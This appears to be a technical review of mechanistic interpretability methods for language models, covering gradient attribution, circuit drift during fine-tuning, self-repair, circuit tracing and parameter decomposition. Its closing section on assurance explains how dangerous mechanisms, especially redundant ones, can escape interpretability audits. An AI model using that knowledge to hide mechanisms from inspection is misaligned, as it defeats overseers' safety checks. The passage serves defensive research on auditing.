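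The two kinds of memorised text differed more in their response to the rest of the training data. After about 256 steps, the cosine with updates from other data became negative for repeated texts, so ordinary training kept erasing them, but it stayed near zero for rare texts. This would explain why a model needs to see some texts repeatedly but retains others after few repetitions. Much of the learning and forgetting happened in the lower layers.

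The researchers then ranked the weights by how much they had contributed to memorising the 64 texts and set the highest-ranked ones to zero in the finished model. They excluded the embeddings because zeroing them damaged predictions on all text. When they counted contributions from only the first 2,000 steps of Pythia-1B's training, zeroing 0.02% of the non-embedding weights removed nearly all the memorised texts. When they also counted contributions from later in training, zeroing 0.002%, or roughly 16,000 weights, was enough. Zeroing fewer weights in this way raised the loss on non-memorised text by less than 0.1.

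Gradients from early in training can therefore locate weights that the finished model needs, which is a much stronger result than the one for the "war" neuron. But the researchers chose and tested the weights on the same texts. They also didn't compare them with weights chosen from the finished model's gradients, so we don't know how much the earlier gradients helped.

Measured by cosine, memorised texts matched their own updates best in MLP layers, but most of the ablated weights were in attention layers. With a single first-layer head ablated, Pythia-1B could reproduce only six of the 64 texts, though its loss on other text also rose by about 0.25. No single head had such an effect in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. Evidently, removing the weights that learn most from a text is not always the most effective way to erase it. Here too, the results cover weights, heads and layers,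 but not neurons.

### Neurons can change after the loss settles

Studies that follow neurons through training suggest that their roles are often temporary. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) examined how a model predicts elements of a programming language, such as the keyword "for". The loss on these elements reached its minimum within the first 4% of training. The model then depended more heavily on whichever neurons it was using at the time, but those neurons kept changing throughout training. Two checkpoints can therefore have the same loss on a behaviour but use different neurons for it.

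*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared changes in neurons with changes in larger units. In these models, each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The correlations between importance rankings at different checkpoints were:

| Comparison | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Whole experts, adjacent checkpoints | 0.99 | 0.92 |
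| Neurons within experts, adjacent checkpoints | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Neurons within experts, first and last checkpoints | 0.34 | 0.45 |

So small changes between neighbouring checkpoints add up to a large one, and an expert's importance can stay almost constant while different neurons inside it become important.

Not every neuron drifts like this. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) followed a group of neurons associated with grammar in Pythia models. These neurons changed more than average early in training and then became relatively stable. Gradient routing can keep a behaviour in chosen neurons from the start of training, but in an ordinary model a researcher has to check whether neurons identified earlier are still responsible for the behaviour.

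### How far circuits move during fine-tuning

*Navigating by Old Maps* also reports how far fine-tuning moved the important weight matrices of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Chen and colleagues used 15 datasets and treated each attention head's matrices separately. In most experiments, the model had to learn a target task while keeping its accuracy on a set of science questions.

Their main measure, circuit distance, adds up how much the effect of each connection has changed:

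distance = Σ |effect after − effect before|

If three connections have effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0 before training and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 after it, the distance is 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8. A second measure, circuit stability, is the rank correlation between circuits found with two random fifths of the data at the same checkpoint. A low value suggests that the model has not yet settled on one way of doing the task. These are the results for two skills and two sets of facts in Mistral-7B, with distances in units of 10⁻⁵:

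| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Attention circuits moved two to three times as far as MLP circuits, and both moved further for skills than for facts. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that attention carries out skills, while MLPs store knowledge in a much larger number of weights, which makes the knowledge harder to move. But the distance is a sum over connections, and the model has about 4,100 attention matrices and only 64 MLP matrices, so some of the gap may reflect this difference in number. The one exception was a task about the gender of pronouns, where the MLP circuit moved slightly further than the attention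 circuit.

The attention distance also depended on how well the model could already do the task. It was between 1.35 and 1.89 for three tasks with an initial accuracy below 40%, and between 0.89 and 1.12 for three with an initial accuracy above 70%. The circuits still moved even when the researchers used only examples that the model already answered correctly.

A circuit that is accurate for one checkpoint can be out of date by the next. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found circuits with faithfulness above 77% in Pythia-1.4B both before and during fine-tuning, but their units and connections changed as training went on.

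### Choosing which weights to train

Many fine-tuning methods use a map of the original model to select important weights, then train those and freeze the rest. Chen and colleagues object that this may freeze weights that the task will need later. They compared training the 800 matrices that their map selected, 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP, and the whole model. On arithmetic, training either set of 800 worked better than training everything, but the map did no better than random selection. With 500 to 4,000 matrices, accuracy was 71% to 76% with the map and 72% to 75% with random selection. The benefit therefore seems to have come from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

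The map did slightly better than random matrices when the aim was to remove biological knowledge. The model forgot 73.6% with the map and 71.6% with random matrices, and its accuracy on the science questions was 45.7% and 44.1%, respectively. When the aim was to remove the skill of continuing repeated patterns, the map's advantage was only 0.3 points for forgetting and 0.8 points for the science questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that maps made before training appear to work because researchers usually test them on knowledge, which moves less. The direction of the results fits that explanation, but the differences are small, and random selection removed 95.2% of the skill, which left little room for improvement.

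Other studies found clearer benefits. In GPT-Neo, training only the weights with the largest gradients disrupted memorised paragraphs, while training random weights had almost no effect. Kialy and Ben-Artzi (2026), in *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, used integrated gradients to choose attention heads and MLP blocks in an image classifier before training it on new categories. The classifier reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for a random selection with the same number of weights. But *CircuitKIT* (2026) found no benefit from a gradient map when fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. Freezing 70% of the weights protected the model's general language ability, but random selection protected it equally well. The experiment used only 500 training examples and one random seed.

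These results may depend on whether the model already has what the training needs. To erase a memorised paragraph, training has to disrupt something that already exists, and a map of the current model can show where it is. An image classifier can likewise reuse learned features for new categories. A new skill may require connections that the model hasn't formed yet, so a map of the original model can't include them. The larger distances for tasks that the model initially did badly support this explanation, but it doesn't account for the result on yes-or-no questions, where the model could presumably already read the passage.

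In a follow-up study, *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tried to predict the map a model would have after training. They trained the model on 1% of the data with 1% of the usual learning rate, then extrapolated the change in each attribution score. For example, if a score rises from 0.20 to 0.21 and the full training is about 50 times as long, the simplest prediction is 0.70. Their formula also lets the rate of change vary, and they averaged over ten extrapolation distances because nobody knows in advance how far training will go.

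They trained 20% of the individual weights in Mistral-7B, chosen in different ways, and measured accuracy on the target task:

| Weights trained | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| Random 20% | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| 20% from the original model's map | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| 20% from a map made after the light training | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| 20% from the predicted map | 98.5% | 98.8% |

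The original map did not help with logic, but it improved arithmetic by 12 points over random selection. In the earlier study, a map did not help with arithmetic, so the type of task can't fully explain whether a map helps. The two studies also used different units and ways of finding them, and the earlier one required the model to preserve a second ability. Training all weights gave very poor results, which suggests that the training settings did not suit every condition. Unsuitable settings can't easily explain the 31-point gap between the original map and the map made after light training, because both select the same number of weights.

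Gradient maps may also go out of date more slowly than others. In their first study, Chen and colleagues measured less movement during fine-tuning with attribution patching than with a learned mask, with a distance of 1.27 instead of 1.55 on arithmetic. Accuracy there was about the same, at 73% and 74%, but on the pronoun task it was 91% with attribution patching and 84% with the mask. A likely reason is that training also follows gradients, so it is about to change the weights that have large gradients now. For a skill the model has yet to learn, it is therefore worth training briefly, computing the gradient map again, and checking that the selected weights do better than the same number of random ones.

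## How much of the model's computation the scores capture

A gradient map can be up to date and accurate for every neuron and still describe only a small part of what the model does. Curvature causes some of the gaps, and researchers can reduce these by using more steps or by actually patching neurons. Other gaps would remain even if every score exactly equalled the effect of patching that neuron. A contrast cancels whatever the two examples share, some methods hold attention fixed, and scores for single neurons don't show how neurons work together or what would replace them if they were removed.

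### What both examples share

A contrast can cancel much of the model's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that a large share of the latents active on a prompt usually do something basic. On addition problems, many latents represent only that the text is about numbers, or make numbers in general more likely. The model needs these latents, but they do much the same for 36 + 59 as for 36 + 58, so comparing the two problems would give them scores near zero.

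Common tests of faithfulness don't detect this gap. If a researcher replaces all activations outside a circuit with those from the second problem, the latents for "this is arithmetic" stay active, because their activations are the same on both problems. The circuit then appears to work on its own, although it relies on these latents. Setting them to zero would reveal the dependence.

Contrasting two prompts can reveal latents that a map of one prompt leaves out because they are inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which are active by default until a familiar name switches them off. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper that describes the method, that a graph of active latents omits these when the model answers a question about Michael Jordan. They found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented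 "Michael Batkin", where the latents stay active.

### Why a head attends where it does

Circuit tracing holds attention patterns fixed, as RelP does, so it can show what a head copied but not why the head attended to that token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", and the graph has a strong connection from the "Sally" in the prompt to the answer. The graph doesn't show that the head attended to this token because "Aunt" came before it. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter B among the options but omits how the model identified option B as correct.

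Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in part of this. Before softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the position that is looking and the position it looks at. If latents i with activations a_i describe the first position and latents j with activations b_j describe the second, the score is a sum over pairs, plus bias and error terms:

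score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_i · W v_j)

Here v_i and v_j are the latents' directions and W combines the head's query and key matrices. In the "Sally" example, the important pairs showed heads attending to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles specifically. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle information from the "Sally" token for 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice example, some heads attended to a latent that marks correct answers, and moving this latent to another option changed the model's choice.

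The number of terms is a problem because, with 200 active latents at each position, one head has 40,000 pairs of latents to consider for a single pair of tokens. The sum also explains only the raw score, whereas the final weight depends on how that score compares with the scores of all other positions. Contrasting examples may help narrow the search. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses them to find small sets of directions that determine attention in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

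### Redundant neurons

Suppose the metric is min(1, h₁ + h₂), and both neurons fall from 1 on the original example to 0 on the counterfactual. Either neuron is enough by itself. Patching both removes the whole metric, but most scores give no hint of this:

| Method | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one neuron | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × difference, at the original | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, moving one neuron | 0 | 0 |
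| Integrated gradients, moving both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × difference, at the counterfactual | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients gives two redundant neurons credit only if its path changes both activations. The local gradient at the original input gives them no credit, because they have more activation than needed and the slope is zero. At the counterfactual, the local gradient gives each neuron credit for the whole change, so their scores add up to twice the true effect.

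Moving both neurons finds them but doesn't show how they are related. Each would also score 0.5 if the metric were their product, so that both were necessary, or their average, so that they worked independently. To tell these cases apart, we need the interaction, where an effect is the amount by which a patch lowers the metric:

interaction = effect(both) − effect(h₁) − effect(h₂)

This is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the redundant neurons, 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the product, and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the average. Measuring it for every pair is infeasible, since the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs. Measuring pairs also wouldn't be enough, because if any one of three neurons can produce the behaviour, removing two of them changes nothing.

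A check that takes less computation is to patch a neuron in both directions. Removing h₁ from the original has no effect, but restoring h₁ alone in the counterfactual raises the metric from 0 to 1. A neuron with this pattern probably has a substitute. The product shows the reverse pattern, since removing one neuron lowers the metric to 0 and restoring one alone has no effect.

### Self-repair

Two redundant neurons are both active in the intact model. In self-repair, other components change their behavior only after a researcher damages part of the model. For example, GPT-2's backup heads take over copying names after such damage.

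McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a seven-billion-parameter model recalling facts. They measured how much each layer added directly to the logit of the model's answer, and how far the logit fell when they ablated that layer. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since later layers lose the ablated layer's output too. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the logit, and later MLPs that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might encourage layers to back each other up, so dropout can't be the cause.

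Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers had substantial self-repair, though it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Ablating a head that had been raising the logit sometimes made the logit rise.

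Part of the repair, possibly 30%, involves no backup component. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits, and removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller. If this measure is S before the ablation and S′ after it, and no other component responds, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

With a logit of 10, a direct contribution of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. How often S/S′ exceeds 1 depends on the method of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, replacing the head's output with its output from unrelated text gave a ratio above 1 for 90.66% of tokens. Replacing it with its average did so for 98.75%, and replacing it with zero did so for 100%. RelP holds this measure constant, so its scores leave out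 this kind of repair.

Other repair comes from components that normally counteract the ablated one. Rushing and Nanda traced some of it to a few MLP neurons that partly erase a head's output and have less to erase when the head is ablated. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt, so a fixed list wouldn't cover them. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small are removed, 39% of the self-repair comes from two heads that normally lower the copied name's logit.

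For example, suppose neuron *a* has an activation of 1, a later neuron is *b* = ReLU(1 − 2*a*), and the metric is *a* + *b*. In the original model, *b* is 0 and the whole metric comes from *a*. Setting *a* to 0 raises *b* to 1, so the metric doesn't change. Patching therefore assigns *a* an effect of 0, as does integrated gradients along a path that moves only *a*. The gradient at the original activation gives *a* a score of 1, because *b* responds only once *a* falls below 0.5. This score predicts the effect of patching badly but correctly identifies the neuron that produced the output. Neuron *b* scores 0 because its activation is 0. To find it, a researcher would have to ablate *a* and then compute a second map.

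Self-repair also makes circuits look larger than they are. In the "Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, presumably because those heads could no longer compensate.

### How much circuit tracing covers

Most gradient studies report how well a few selected units reproduce one behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the model their method explains. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent takes input from one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then drew a graph for each prompt, showing the active latents, their effects on each other, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

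Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents and an error of 21.7%. When the first transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most probable next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test was deliberately hard, using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, errors that look small in each layer can add up and change which token the model predicts.

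Two scores measure the same problem within a graph. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from latents or prompt tokens rather than from errors, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. A high value is good, unlike for the completeness of a circuit. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. If every node gets 80% of its input from latents or prompt tokens, the completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.64 for two-step paths and 0.41 for four-step paths. In one example, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer, which tend to produce longer paths, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

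These graphs are still too large to read. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes, the default setting, lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 nodes lowered the score to 0.58. The published diagrams are even simpler, because the researchers group latents by hand and leave out those they consider uninteresting.

A graph might also reproduce the model's output through a different computation. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing some activations in both the model and its substitute and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The graphs still contained information about the model, since the predicted influence of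 one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs can explain much less on unusual inputs. When someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

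A map of actual neurons has no reconstruction error, because the neurons are part of the model itself, but it still has the other limits. Like error nodes, the neurons below the cutoff can carry influence on the output that the map doesn't explain, and few neuron studies report how much.

### Decomposing the weights

Transcoders explain a substitute for the MLPs. A different approach is to divide the model's own weights into parts, so that only a few are needed for any one text. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into components that add up to the original model. For each example, the method uses gradients to estimate each component's importance, keeps the k highest-scoring components, and trains them to reproduce the model's output without the rest.

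In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced the gradients, arguing that gradient attributions are often poor approximations of causal importance and can fail basic sanity checks. The older gradient-based method also required researchers to guess k in advance, and each component needed as much memory as the whole model. Attribution errors matter more here than in a map of a finished model, because the scores determine which components training will adjust.

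Their version divides each weight matrix W into many simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece, or subcomponent, detects one direction v_c in its input and writes one direction u_c to its output. A single neuron's output weights have this form, but a subcomponent can also combine many neurons or several attention heads. A small network predicts each subcomponent's importance g, from 0 to 1, on each input. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, which leaves it intact if g = 1 and can shrink it by any amount if g = 0, and requires the model's output to stay the same. A penalty keeps g low, so a subcomponent can keep a high value only if removing it would change the model's output.

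Random ablation can miss redundancy. Suppose the metric is min(1, h₁ + h₂) and the method wrongly gives both parts g = 0. Multiplying each part by a random number between 0 and 1 lowers the metric by only 1/6 on average, although removing both lowers it by 1. With ten parts, any one of which is enough to keep the metric at 1, the metric falls in only about one in 3.6 million random draws.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversary that searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose full or partial removal changes the output most. At Goodfire, an interpretability company, they applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 of which were still in use after training. An average of 205 were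 needed at each token position.

These 205 subcomponents do not reproduce the model exactly. The model's loss is 2.71, and keeping only the subcomponents marked as important raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that range after 8% to 12% of its training. The adversary changed the predictions much more. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents can therefore change the output completely. The true worst case may be worse still, because the adversary follows gradients and can get stuck where the metric is flat.

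### Why a faithful circuit can be a poor explanation

The same model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents responsible, with and without the adversary. The table shows the probability of "her" under three tests:

| Subcomponents | Only these | Others restored at random | Others chosen by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, found without the adversary | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
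| 150, found with the adversary | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six carry information about a female subject from "princess" to the next position, and the other two respond to "lost" by promoting pronouns. The circuit more than meets the usual standard for faithfulness, since it predicts "her" with more confidence than the whole model does. This is partly because it leaves out computations that favour other words. The explanation doesn't cover those computations or how the model limits their effect.

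A metric that compares only "her" with "his" would make the omission even harder to notice, because anything that raises or lowers both words equally cancels out. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) sets the harder target of approximating the model's full output with a subgraph of a given size.

The choice of dataset can mislead in the same way. For "The prince lost", the researchers found another six subcomponents that are enough to produce "his". These also produce "his" on the princess prompt. On a dataset that contained only princes, this circuit would look faithful even though it gives the wrong answer for a princess. Of the 150 subcomponents in the larger princess graph, 95 appear at the same positions in the prince graph, so the model uses many of the same subcomponents for both answers. Contrasting the two prompts would miss any shared subcomponents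 that do the same thing on both.

One could object that the adversary is unfair because it creates combinations of weights that the model never uses. In Li and Janson's terms, it looks for the most damaging way to spoof the rest of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues partly agree. Requiring complete robustness might rule out valid explanations, since an adversary can exploit random interference from unused parts, and they don't know how much robustness is enough.

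A simpler experiment from the same study doesn't depend on the adversary. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Ablating certain attention subcomponents in layer 1 reduces this to 0.015. But when the researchers kept only the subcomponents in their 158-part graph and made the same ablation, the probability stayed at about 1. Even though the circuit gives the same answer as the model when both are intact, it responds differently to the ablation, so reproducing an output isn't enough to show that a circuit works as the model does.

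The bracket example also shows that interactions depend on the metric. Ablating two MLP subcomponents separately reduces the probability of ">" to 0.158 and 0.243, and ablating both reduces it to 0.046. The separate drops in probability add up to 0.69, but the joint drop is only 0.50, which suggests that the two overlap. The separate increases in log-loss add up to 2.05, but the joint increase is 2.48, which suggests that each partly compensates for the loss of the other. The separate drops in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), add up to 3.19 and the joint drop is 3.22, so the two hardly interact on this metric.

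Parameter decomposition still relies on gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues use gradient attributions to graph the connections between subcomponents, and they warn that these attributions will underestimate effects that pass through saturated attention. They also stress that the graph records how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt, but not the function that relates them, so the graph alone isn't enough to compute the model's output. Their 67-million-parameter model is also about a hundredth of the size of the models in many of the neuron studies.

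### Screening, debugging and assurance

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Knowing only some of the mechanisms can be enough to achieve a practical goal, even when it is far from enough to predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

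For screening, a map only has to reduce hundreds of thousands of neurons to a list short enough to test. It can miss some relevant neurons if the ones it finds are useful. A partial map can also be enough for debugging, because the researcher already has a specific failure and can check whether a proposed fix works. Researchers at OpenAI used attribution to find a latent that could make two kinds of unwanted behaviour better or worse, without having to explain the rest of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a single subcomponent to make their model complete emoticons with a surprised face. Fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, but the direct edit needed no training examples. Speed also helps, and Lindsey and colleagues report that when their method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours.

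How well a map of a model's computation can show that the model is safe depends on what the map has missed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that an examination would detect it a quarter of the time and raise a false alarm in 1% of safe models. An alarm would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 74%, but no alarm would lower it only to 7.8%. To lower it to 0.1%, the examination would have to detect about 99% of such mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues similarly think that their own method could catch some problems, but that finding none would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

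The detection rate may also be lowest for the mechanisms that matter most. Researchers choose contrasts for behaviours they already suspect, and the scrambled malware request shows that an unusual input can fall outside what a transcoder has learned. A dangerous mechanism with a backup can also score zero in every test that removes one unit at a time. Before relying on a map for assurance, a developer would have to plant mechanisms of this kind and measure how many the method finds.
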